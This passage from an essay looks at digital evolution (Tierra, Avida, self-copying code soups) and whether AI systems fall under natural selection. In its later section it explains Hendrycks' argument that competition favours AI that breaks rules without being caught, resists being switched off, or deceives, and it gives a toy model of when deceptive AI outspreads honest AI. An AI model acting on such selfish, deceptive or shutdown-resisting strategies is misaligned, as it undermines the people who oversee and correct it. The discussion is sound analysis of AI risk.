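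This ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a free block of memory of that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and releases the copy to run by itself. Tierra introduces about one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and occasionally changes instructions elsewhere in memory. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine Ray called the reaper starts deleting programs, beginning mostly with those that are old or make many errors.

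Ray gave the ancestor only the ability to copy itself, but runs typically produced parasites within a few million instructions. The simplest came from a change to a single bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures itself only to that point and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It then copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

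The offspring can still reproduce if a full-length program is nearby. Tierra prevents programs from writing over one another but lets them run one another's code, so the short program, a parasite, uses the copying routine of the longer one, its host. The parasite has barely half as much to copy, which is an advantage as long as there are enough hosts. When hosts become rare, parasites can't find a routine to run and their numbers fall, and then the hosts recover. Ray observed repeated cycles like those of predators and prey.

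In some runs, a type with 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and a parasite with 51 instructions got past the resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that used their code and made it copy them instead, driving the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, followed by 27-instruction cheaters that intercepted control as it passed between them.

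In one test, Ray switched off mutation and ran 20 types of self-copying program of different sizes together. Only the eight smallest survived. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 types survived, including the parasite. This is a single comparison, but some predators and parasites in nature also allow more species to survive by holding back the strongest competitors.

At the start of a run, the selective environment consisted of memory, processing time and the reaper. Other programs later became part of that environment, and traits such as resistance to parasites were useful only because of them. Selection turned programs that had no history together into a community adapted to one another, as it did with Mizuuchi and colleagues' RNA.

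Ray ran his evolving programs on a virtual computer simulated on a real one, partly because programs evolving directly in a real machine's code might turn into viruses that would be hard to get rid of.

### How programs earn processing time in Avida

In Tierra, being short was usually the surest way for a program to leave more copies. In Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, programs can also gain processing time by doing calculations. Avida became the most widely used digital system for studying evolution, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013).

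The best-known Avida experiment is by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs on a grid, one to a cell. The program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Every instruction copied had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and every copy of the whole program had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. That comes to an average of

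$$50 \times 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225$$

mutations per copy. A new copy went into a neighbouring cell or its parent's own and replaced whatever was there. Competition was therefore high in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because every birth caused a death.

Programs could read in strings of 32 zeros and ones and output new strings. If the output was the correct answer to one of nine logic functions, the program ran faster from then on. The easiest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. These gains multiplied together, so a program that performed two of the easiest functions ran four times as fast. A program's expected number of copies depended on how fast it ran and how many steps it needed to copy itself. If a mutation produced EQU but doubled the number of steps, the program would still multiply 16 times as fast.

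EQU compares two strings and puts a 1 wherever they match. For 0011 and 0101, the answer is 1001. This is easy for a person, but the only logical operation in Avida's instruction set is "not and", and a program must combine at least five of them correctly to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

Of 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU. In another 50, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the eight simpler functions, and no population evolved it, even though these populations tried out more variants on average. No particular simple function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two simple functions at a time, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

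Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful line of descent in full. Programs in that line differed from their parents at 111 steps, the last of which produced EQU. Of those steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer do so. Removing any one of 35 of that program's 60 instructions would also have destroyed the function.

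The experiment supports the earlier point that complicated adaptations need copying. Critics might say that the researchers biased the result by rewarding the intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful, which is fair if the question is how an eye could evolve. Still, people decided what would be useful in Avida. They did not decide how a program should perform EQU or which programs should reproduce, so Avida falls between selective breeding and natural selection in the wild.

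### Several ways of making a living

In that experiment, a program received the same reward for a function however many others performed it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, instead matched each of the nine functions to a resource that flowed in at a steady rate and that programs used up. In a simplified example, if ten programs share 100 units of a resource, each gets ten units, but if 100 programs share them, each gets one. A program that can use a resource that few others do then does well even if it copies itself slowly.

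The populations had 3,000 programs, with no parasites and no separate regions where different types could shelter. When resources were very scarce, the functions weren't worth performing, and one type living on a basic allowance of processing time took over. When resources were superabundant, the fastest copier took over. At intermediate levels, several types evolved from one ancestor and coexisted, up to six in a single run. Each type used more of at least one resource than any other type did. In a community of six that Chow and colleagues examined, every type could recover from low numbers, which is characteristic of frequency-dependent selection. The number of types rose for a while and then levelled off.

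### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that a person had written, so neither showed that self-copying could start without a designer. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started from random code. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. In each round the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and cut it in half again. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions. The researchers did not score or reward the strings.

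Nothing much happens in such a soup at first, but in some runs a string eventually appears that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself, whatever the partner contains. There are then two copiers, and both can do the same in the next round. Copiers took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation, because strings were already changing one another.

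When the researchers added one handwritten copier to a random soup and ran the soup for 128 rounds, copiers took over only 22% of the time. If the copier happens to come second in a pair, its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. This is an example of drift, which can remove a useful trait while it is still rare.

The 2024 paper concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, not through random changes. A follow-up by some of the same researchers at Google reached a different conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that can recognise a copier before it has spread. The ordinary soup went through about five million programs on average before the first copier appeared. Drawing every string at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when about half the characters were instructions. Interaction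 between programs was therefore no better at finding copiers than random drawing with a well-chosen share of instructions. It was necessary for the takeover, however, because strings that never affect one another cannot spread.

This correction separates the first copier's arrival, which is a matter of chance, from its takeover, which is a matter of selection. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found the same division in the programming language SUBLEQ, where the shortest copier they could write was 60 characters long. No copier ever appeared from random code, even after billions of runs. But when they put one in by hand, its copies quickly and often took over.

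They also tried the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The first copiers used a clumsy method of writing to their neighbours, and several kinds coexisted. More robust copiers, which used an instruction for moving whole blocks of memory, then replaced them. Several such takeovers often happened in a row.

The mathematician Nils Barricelli explored this idea in the 1950s, using numbers in a computer's memory that followed simple rules for copying and shifting. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) finds his work quite close to the 2024 soup, since in both, self-copying structures arise from local rules rather than from anyone's design.

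### Real selection or a simulation of it?

The philosopher Robert Pennock, who worked on the EQU experiment, regards Avida as a true instance of evolution. One could argue instead that a computer only simulates selection, just as a flight simulator only simulates flight. In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007), Pennock uses Tierra and Avida to examine what separates a simulation of something from another instance of it. *Exploring the Relationship between Experiences with Digital Evolution*, which is about teaching with Avida, gives his main reason, which is that the causes of evolution operate in Avida and produce outcomes that nobody has fixed in advance.

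A spreadsheet that calculates how the shares of bacteria A and B change over fifty generations is a simulation. It contains no bacteria, only a formula with growth rates of 1.1 and 1.0 that somebody typed in. In Avida, by contrast, each program is a real sequence of instructions in a real memory chip, and when it copies itself there are two such sequences. Nobody enters its growth rate, so researchers have to let the programs run and count the copies to find out which variant is fitter.

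Ray drew nearly the same line. He complained that in most earlier simulations the "genomes" were only data, and the main program copied whichever ones passed its test. They could not copy themselves or discover new ways to succeed. That definition of selection is too strict, because a virus can't copy itself without its host either. Lehman, Clune and colleagues treat this kind of test as the digital counterpart of artificial selection, and competition for memory or processing time as the counterpart of natural selection, and they count both as evolution (*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018). They asked other researchers for cases in which digital evolution had surprised them and received 90, which fits Pennock's point that the outcomes are not built in.

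*Introduction to digital evolution*, a guide for newcomers to artificial life research, points out that evolution works differently in plants and animals, but nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

Critics reasonably question what such experiments can teach biologists. Huneman, a philosopher of biology, argues that the experiments provide only candidate explanations for patterns in nature, where every causal process interacts with many others. The Nature Institute's *Digital Evolution?* rejects the idea that evolution is an algorithm. It says that people who hold this view imagine matter as inert and carrying out rules perfectly, and that physics describes no such matter.

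These objections are about whether results from computers apply to organisms. If Avida leaves out something important about living matter, it may be a poor guide to organisms. That wouldn't change the fact that one program's share of the memory grew, or why it grew, so we can find out whether selection acts on software without inferring anything about organisms.

Selection in Avida and Tierra is literal, but the ecological terms used to describe these systems are analogies, and some are loose. "Energy" in Avida means permission to carry out an instruction, and a Tierran parasite doesn't eat anything. Fortuna and colleagues call Ray's parasites "cheaters", and Ray noted that they did their hosts no direct harm except by competing with them.

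None of these systems is truly cut off from life, as a defender of the ecological argument might point out, since people built the computers and pay for the electricity. But every program in Tierra had the same electricity supply, so that supply cannot explain why the 45-instruction program spread at the expense of the ancestor.

### Why digital worlds stall

The best evidence for the ecological view is that most of these systems, if left running, fairly soon settle into a nearly stable state and then produce nothing fundamentally new, according to the computer scientist Taylor (2015) in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He knew of no artificial system interesting enough that its owner could not bear to switch it off. Taylor uses "open-ended evolution" to mean that new, surprising and sometimes more complex organisms keep appearing.

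Ray described his own system as open-ended, but he had already seen signs of trouble. In his longest runs, the programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion computing steps, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800 instructions and mostly stayed in that range. Two populations whose programs grew longer than that died out. Ray suspected that these programs had become too long to copy accurately, which is the same problem as in Eigen's puzzle about long genomes. The arithmetic supports his suspicion. At one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, a program of 80 instructions averages less than 0.1 errors per copy, while one of 1,000 instructions averages between 0.4 and 1.

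The RNA in Spiegelman's laboratory, by contrast, lost most of its sequence. The simplest explanation for both results is that selection favors whatever leaves more copies in a particular environment, and a simple environment may offer few ways to do that. In a test tube of replicase, an RNA molecule can succeed only by being copied quickly. Avida's nine functions give programs more ways to succeed, but after a program has evolved all nine, there are no others to find.

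Taylor thinks that open-ended evolution has five requirements:

1. Individuals must be robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
2. The medium they live in must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
3. They must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Small changes must often lead from one workable design to another.
5. Something must keep driving the population to change.

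On the medium, Taylor argues that researchers have concentrated too much on calculation. Some of the most remarkable events in the history of life were the evolution of new ways to sense and act on the world, such as eyes and wings, which exploited existing properties of light and air. A program in Avida has nothing comparable to exploit, so it can't evolve a way to detect something that its designers did not include.

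The drive for change involves ecology more directly. Taylor says competition for limited matter, energy or space is enough for selection, but if the environment stays the same, the population may adapt to it and stop changing. In nature the environment keeps changing, partly because it includes other organisms that are also evolving. Chow and colleagues give the example of bacteria growing on a single kind of sugar, which can split into several types because the waste products of one become food for another. In their own system, the nine resources came from outside, and programs could not create new ones.

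Taylor also asks whether digital organisms should have to maintain themselves. A living body decays unless it keeps repairing itself, whereas a program in Tierra stays in memory unless something deletes or alters it. If programs decayed, they would have to use some processing time for repair, which would make them more like the self-maintaining cells that Jaeger considers essential. Taylor leaves open whether this matters. If it does, the weaker form of Jaeger's claim about open-ended evolution would be right, even though Tierra and Avida show that selection itself doesn't need self-maintenance.

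### What researchers have achieved since

Researchers have made progress on several of these requirements. Taylor objected that Tierra and Avida protect programs from being overwritten, which makes survival easy but limits how programs can affect one another. The random soups of 2024 have no such protection, so a program that copies itself has to survive interactions with programs that can overwrite it. A more robust kind of copier can replace a fragile one, as happened in the soup of Z80 programs.

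Avida now has a richer ecology than it had in 2003. Fortuna and colleagues describe a version in which parasites live inside host programs and take some of their processing time. A parasite can infect a host only if the two perform at least one function in common. When a parasite is widespread, hosts that perform different functions do better, and then parasites that share a function with those hosts do better too. In some other versions, programs with matching functions benefit each other, as a flower and its pollinator do. In others, predators evolve from prey after a mutation gives them an instruction to attack. In all these versions, part of what makes a program successful keeps changing because the programs around it change.

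But these systems have not yet achieved open-endedness in Taylor's sense. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it is an open question how much complexity such worlds can produce. Taylor had suggested that digital evolution makes too little use of the ways organisms combine, such as bacteria picking up genes from one another or two species merging into one. Knierim and colleagues tested whether the copiers in their soup arose by joining pieces that had formed earlier, and found that they didn't need to. They still think such combining is important in biology, and say nobody has yet found a good way to reproduce it in programs of this kind.

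The stall is therefore a serious limit on what selection has done in software so far. The ecological view offers a plausible explanation, which is that a population alone in unchanging surroundings may soon run out of ways to improve. But this explanation only works if selection was happening before the population stalled, and the neighbours that keep evolution going can themselves be programs. Adding one parasite, a program of 45 instructions, to Ray's 20 types doubled the number of types that survived.

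## Are AI systems really outside the ecology of life on Earth?

The argument from ecological fit includes the factual claim that AI systems belong to no community of living things. By the argument's own standard, a member of such a community depends on other living things, has adapted together with them and helps to sustain them. AI systems depend completely on living things. People constantly shape these systems, which have begun to change how people live, but the systems do little to sustain living things.

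### What keeps a model running

Most of the AI models that people use run in data centres, where servers need power, cooling and repairs. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, and by 50% in data centres that focus on AI. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand.

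The United Nations University's water institute, UNU-INWEH, has a lower estimate of 448 terawatt-hours for data centres' electricity use in 2025. Its report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), attributes about a fifth of this to AI, with the rest going to other uses such as hosting websites and company records. It estimates the water footprint of all 448 terawatt-hours at 4.5 trillion litres, or about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. AI's share would then be about 90 terawatt-hours and 0.9 trillion litres.

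The water figures are rough because they depend heavily on how a power station works. According to *UN Scientists* (2026), a release from the UN information centre UNRIC, replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70% on average but raises its water footprint more than thirtyfold. Bioenergy comes from plants and other organic matter, so a data centre that runs on it depends quite directly on living things.

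Other data centres depend on living things less directly. Miners dig up metals for the chips and cables, factory workers make the chips, and engineers keep the power stations running. All these people need food and air. Their bread comes from wheat, which needs soil that worms help keep healthy, so a data centre depends on worms too, though less directly than Murphy's squirrel does. Gas-fired power stations also burn gas formed from the remains of organisms that died long ago, and the gas needs oxygen to burn, which cyanobacteria and plants added to the air.

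In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey points out that AI devices have depended fully on people from the start, while people do not depend fully on AI. Machines that could maintain themselves would change this, but today a model would soon stop running if all the people who keep it running stopped work.

The supplies are also limited. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027, and it also describes a scramble for grid connections. UNRIC reports that the grid operator has paused approvals of new data centres around Dublin until 2028. Shortages like these raise the level of competition between models, which Godfrey-Smith calls alpha.

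Rainfall and other environmental conditions can also be part of the selective environment for AI models, because they can affect which models spread. If a drought reduces the output of hydroelectric dams and power becomes expensive, companies have a reason to run more copies of models that use less electricity.

AI's dependence on living things doesn't make it a member of the community of life. A hammer also depends on miners, and nobody calls it a member. But this dependence does mean that AI is not cut off from the living world.

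### People as AI's environment

People affect AI systems more directly than any other living things do. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. After release, people decide how much to use them. UNU-INWEH estimates that ChatGPT alone processes about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

People shape AI by changing models and by choosing among them, but only choosing among them is selection. Suppose two models score 50 and 70 for how helpful users find them, so the average is 60. Developers could retrain both and raise each score by 10, bringing the average to 70. Each model has left one successor, so the whole improvement is in the transmission term of Price's equation. Alternatively, developers could withdraw the model that scored 50 and run two copies of the one that scored 70, without retraining either. The average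 would again rise to 70, but entirely through the selection term.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares retraining to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, in which offspring inherit what their parents gained during life. Biologists associate this idea with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and mostly reject it for animals, but it describes retraining quite well because whatever a model gains from one round of feedback can pass to the next version.

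GPT-4o is a well-known case of people choosing among models. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested. Some had grown attached to the older model's warm manner, and a few described its removal as the loss of a friend. Within days OpenAI restored access for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

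A trait of the model affected how long the model lasted, because people responded to that trait. Selection by survival requires this kind of effect, although one model is too few to show a general pattern. OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o had influenced the personality of later models. If so, the warmth lasted longer than the model did, but engineers passed it on deliberately, so this again belongs in the transmission term.

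The users' attachment could have this effect whether or not it was good for them, just as an orchid without nectar still gets visits from pollinators if it looks enough like a flower that has some. But a company made the final decisions, both to restore the model and to retire it. Such choices by firms and markets are a large part of what selects AI systems today.

AI systems change people too. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists partner choice, career opportunities and access to education among the things AI already influences. People train AI on what they do, and AI then affects what they do next. Lewontin's pair of equations describes this kind of mutual influence, if $O$ stands for AI systems and $E$ for the people around them.

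Whether people's adjustment to chatbots counts as co-adaptation depends on how strictly one uses the word. Australian black snakes inherit their tolerance of toad poison, whereas people have adjusted to chatbots by learning. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, less than a generation ago, so human genes have had almost no time to respond.

### Does AI give anything back?

By Murphy's standard, a species should return to the cycles around it about as much as it takes. AI does badly on this. UNU-INWEH estimates that AI hardware could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, and no organism feeds on discarded chips. Generating electricity for data centres in 2025 released greenhouse gases equivalent to 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. People already release carbon dioxide faster than plants and oceans can remove it.

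AI might help other living things indirectly. UNU-INWEH mentions better climate models and environmental monitoring. The IEA thinks that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of global consumption, if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. But it also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in the same year, so AI could raise or lower energy use overall. Even a large saving would only reduce the damage to forests and rivers, without feeding anything that lives in them.

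Viruses, crops and tools show how differently the three relations can combine.

| | Living things it needs | How they shape it | What it returns to food webs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus of ocean bacteria | Bacteria, to make its copies | Bacteria evolve defences against it | Nutrients from the cells it bursts |
| Maize | People to sow it, and soil microbes | Farmers choose which seeds to sow | Food, stalks and roots |
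| Hammer | People to make it | Makers and users change the design | Almost nothing, until the handle rots |
| Language model | People to build, power and copy it | People write its training text and choose which models to keep | Almost nothing directly |

Like maize, a language model depends on people and is shaped by them. Maize kernels stay on the cob, so the plant can hardly spread without farmers, just as a model can hardly spread without someone to run it. But a model, like a hammer, returns little or nothing to food webs, whereas maize feeds people and other animals.

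Rainey also discusses hammers in the 2023 paper. Their design changes over generations, they extend what people can do, and people come to rely on them. He accepts that the parallel with AI is close, but thinks AI differs because it can learn and respond to its user immediately, which lets the two come to depend on each other much faster.

The material a virus returns to the ocean strongly affects the ecosystem, but it affects selection among viruses only if it changes how many copies each variant leaves.

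People are an even harder case for the defender. Modern industrial society does badly on Murphy's flowchart, largely because of what it does to other species. If failing to sustain the community of life put something outside natural selection, people in industrial societies would be outside it too. But some of them still have more children than others, partly because of heritable differences, and biologists still treat them as subject to natural selection.

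### Could people and AI become one individual?

Some biologists think the relationship between people and AI could become much closer than the one between farmers and maize. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that if people and AI become increasingly dependent on each other, they could function as "an integrated evolutionary individual". Selection would then act on human–AI pairs or groups as units, favouring some over others.

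Such mergers have happened before, in what biologists call major transitions in individuality. In each one, things that used to reproduce separately became parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Rainey and Hochberg mainly compare a merger of people and AI to the complex cell, which arose when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. In their scenario, according to the Max Planck Institute, people could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information.

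For this, the combination must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, which dependence alone does not ensure. It is not obvious how two things that reproduce separately could start reproducing together. In the 2023 paper, Rainey answers that something outside them can impose joint reproduction at first, as scaffolding holds up an unfinished building.

He illustrates this with Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell's experiment on bacteria. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers kept 30 of the 60 communities and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the green bacteria took over because they grew slightly faster. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, the mixture was still there after 35 rounds.

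The red bacteria survived in the second case because their survival depended on that of the whole community. A well in which green had nearly taken over left no descendants, no matter how much its green cells had multiplied. The bacteria could not keep the mixture even themselves, so the researchers' rule did it for them. Rainey expects that if such a rule lasted long enough, selection would favour bacteria whose interactions kept the mixture stable, until the communities no longer needed the rule. As with Australia's black snakes, selection would come first and produce the co-adaptation.

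A law or custom could tie the copying of AI to human reproduction. Rainey imagines a society in which everyone must carry an AI device, and parents must have its contents copied to a device for each child. People and their devices would then pass on their traits together, although the devices could not reproduce by themselves. He says families already do something like this when they hand down phones with the apps and accounts still on them. He worries that a state or a religious group could abuse the arrangement by controlling what the devices pass on.

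### Three routes and what children would inherit

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* contrasts AI, which people made, with microbes that had separate histories before they met and formed the complex cell. Rainey uses "autogenic" for transitions in which a lineage produces a new component itself and later reproduces together with it.

Most new biological parts, such as a duplicated gene, remain part of the organism that produced them, but transmissible cancers are an exception. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have gained the ability to pass from one animal to another, and they go on evolving long after the animal in which they began has died. A lineage can therefore start as a product of another organism and become subject to selection in its own right, so the fact that people built AI systems is a weak reason to think that natural selection cannot apply to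 them.

Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might become an individual, and they differ mainly in what reproduces.

In one scenario, AI systems persist without having offspring. Companies keep retraining them, and the systems gradually change the conditions under which people live and have children. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. People still inherit their genes, but nothing passes on the combination of person and AI, so it cannot evolve as a unit. It would come closer to doing so if, say, institutions allowed people to have children only when paired with a particular AI system. A person's number of children would then depend on that system, but the combination would still not reproduce as a whole.

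This description fits a service like ChatGPT better than it fits the families of models on Hugging Face, which do leave descendants. Rainey might answer that people copy the models, but viruses also rely on their hosts to copy them. He concedes elsewhere in the paper that the mixture of evolution and design makes it hard to say what counts as reproduction for AI.

Another route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. They could then form partnerships with people, as fungi do with trees. Each side already has its own inheritance, so the difficulty is linking the two so that a successful partnership produces more partnerships of the same kind. Without that link, an AI variant could do well by abandoning its human partner. Rainey expects that the partnership would need something like policing or the ability to choose partners.

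He considers the remaining route, with its rule for copying parents' devices to their children, the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. It needs only a rule that reliably makes a child's AI resemble the parents' AI, so the AI doesn't have to copy itself and human genes don't have to change.

By Rivas-Santisteban's measure, heritability depends heavily on this rule. Suppose families have AI assistants that differ in how often they remind people to see a doctor. If each child receives a copy of the parents' assistant, the heritability of this trait is 1. If every child instead gets the manufacturer's latest model, heritability is 0 and the differences between families disappear in one generation. The second case is closer to what happens now for most people.

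Time is another obstacle. In the first worked example, A needed ten generations to go from half the population to about 72%. If a type of assistant gave families the same advantage, the same change would take ten human generations, or roughly 250 years. Companies now replace their models every few months, so some trait of the assistants would have to persist through hundreds of updates for selection to act on families and their assistants together.

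Businesses could avoid this problem because they don't have to wait for children to grow up. Rainey points out that companies vary and compete but don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and the companies that produced the most copies would become common. Rainey expects that these companies would hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

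In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Thore Schönfeldt writes that it remains unclear how people and replicating AI lineages could evolve into a new evolutionary individual. More generally, depending on one another may not be enough to form one. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* discusses Yohay Carmel's use of size, specialisation and inseparability to judge whether human societies are becoming individuals. People today can hardly live without one another's work, but this does not make their societies reproduce. The same applies to AI. Someone who can no longer find the way home without a phone depends on it, but has not formed a new evolutionary individual with it.

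Even a human–AI composite that reproduced might not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts Rainey and Hochberg's question as productive and asks what further organisation such a composite would need to be a cognitive individual as well.

The proposal remains speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's latest paper sets out conditions for such a transition and does not predict one. Rainey sees no reason to assume that people would be in charge if it did happen. The microbe that became the mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and people could end up in a similar position. Hochberg is calmer, and told the Max Planck Institute that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more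 complex and stable forms of organisation. Both may be right, since mitochondria cannot live alone but have left an enormous number of copies, in nearly every animal and plant.

### Studying AI with ecologists' tools

Researchers have begun to use ecology to study AI without assuming that AI and ecology will merge. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *npj Complexity*) proposes assessing the risks of AI with indicators from theoretical ecology. It develops three such indicators from models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the limits of the approach and how it could contribute to AI policy.

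Using an ecological model to describe AI doesn't make AI part of an ecosystem. Economists have used the equations for predators and prey to describe wages and employment, even though neither is alive. Ecological models can be informative about things that share no ancestry because the mathematics describes how populations grow and affect each other's growth. A given model works for AI only if AI systems affect one another in the ways it assumes.

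AI systems clearly lack an evolutionary history with most living things. No ancestor of a language model competed with squirrels for food or lived in their guts. Mustoe is probably right that most of the information in people's long relationship with other species will never exist in digital form. Some of it does, though, because people have written a great deal about farming, disease, hunting and the weather. Language models train on this writing, so they get part of that history secondhand from humans.

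A few years of interaction with people have already given AI systems an environment in which some spread and others disappear. That environment consists largely of people and the chips and power they supply, and people depend on the same air, soil and plants as other life on Earth.

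## Who or what selects AI systems today?

People do most of the selecting. Companies decide which models to release, keep running and withdraw, and users decide which to use. Writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI risk mostly accept this, but they disagree about how freely people choose and whether those choices will favour AI systems that harm people.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, begins by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones because developers copy and modify earlier versions, and even a model trained from scratch reuses existing designs and data. Some systems will also spread more than others, for instance because they are cheaper or more accurate.

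Hendrycks argues that competition will determine which AI systems spread. Suppose two companies use AI agents to run their advertising, and each pays someone to check every campaign. After a year without mistakes, one company stops checking. Its campaigns now cost less and go out sooner, so the other company has to stop checking too or lose business. Hendrycks expects countries and their armies to hand over decisions to AI for similar reasons. People remain nominally in charge, but they can't choose much differently without falling behind.

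For this reason he sees little point in separating artificial selection from natural selection. He thinks a company that picks whichever AI keeps it competitive is mostly passing on a pressure it didn't create. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

Finally, he argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others and not necessarily on purpose. A cuckoo that leaves its eggs in other birds' nests has more time to find food and lay more eggs. Similarly, an AI agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it. An AI that a company can't easily remove from its operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms that produce altruism among animals would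 do much to make AI systems help people.

He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which came two decades later, learned chess by playing against itself. It was stronger and could learn other games, but nobody could read its strategy from its code. Large language models are even harder to predict, and their developers have discovered some of their abilities only after releasing them.

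This history shows that developers gave up transparency, which they valued, to get better performance. It is weaker evidence of selection for selfishness, because AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue. Much of the change also came from researchers inventing a better method, which belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation.

Hendrycks says that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could suppress the competition that drives natural selection among AI systems. But he challenges anyone who considers this selection negligible to show either that it won't occur, or that AI systems will adapt slowly, differ little and hardly compete.

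### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. He asked in an April 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, why Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments for such an extreme conclusion when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models.

Cowen wanted any such model to assume that, at least in the early days, people will spread the AI systems that please them. He doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to assume that people can use what economists call principal–agent contracts, in which an employer who can't watch a worker all the time ties the worker's rewards to results. If AI systems did no useful work, people might stop investing in them, which would make them rarer.

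A very simple model (not one of Cowen's) shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an honest AI system leaves one copy per generation on average. A deceptive one makes its results look better, so it leaves $1 + g$ copies if nobody catches it, but none if somebody does. If people catch a deceptive system with probability $d$, it leaves $(1-d)(1+g)$ copies on average. That is more than one, so deception spreads, only if

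$$d < \frac{g}{1+g}$$

If deception brings a gain of 10%, honest systems do better as long as people catch more than about 9% of the deceptive ones in each generation. If the gain is 50%, people have to catch more than a third. Deception therefore doesn't necessarily win under competition, but people who want honest assistants still have to be able to identify them, so Cowen's first assumption doesn't guarantee that honesty wins.

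### How Darwinian is the evolution of AI?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely as a reply to Hendrycks. They agree that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that these are minimal and that populations can meet them in very different ways. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place a population on several scales to show whether it is a clear or marginal case of Darwinian evolution. One scale is alpha, the level of competition. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks leaves AI's position on the other scales unclear.

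One scale measures how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. When cells like ours copy DNA, proofreading and repair keep the error rate to about one letter in ten billion or less. Computers can make errors even rarer by checking a copied file against the original. Inheritance is much less faithful between one product and its successor, because a company may change the design, data and training method at once.

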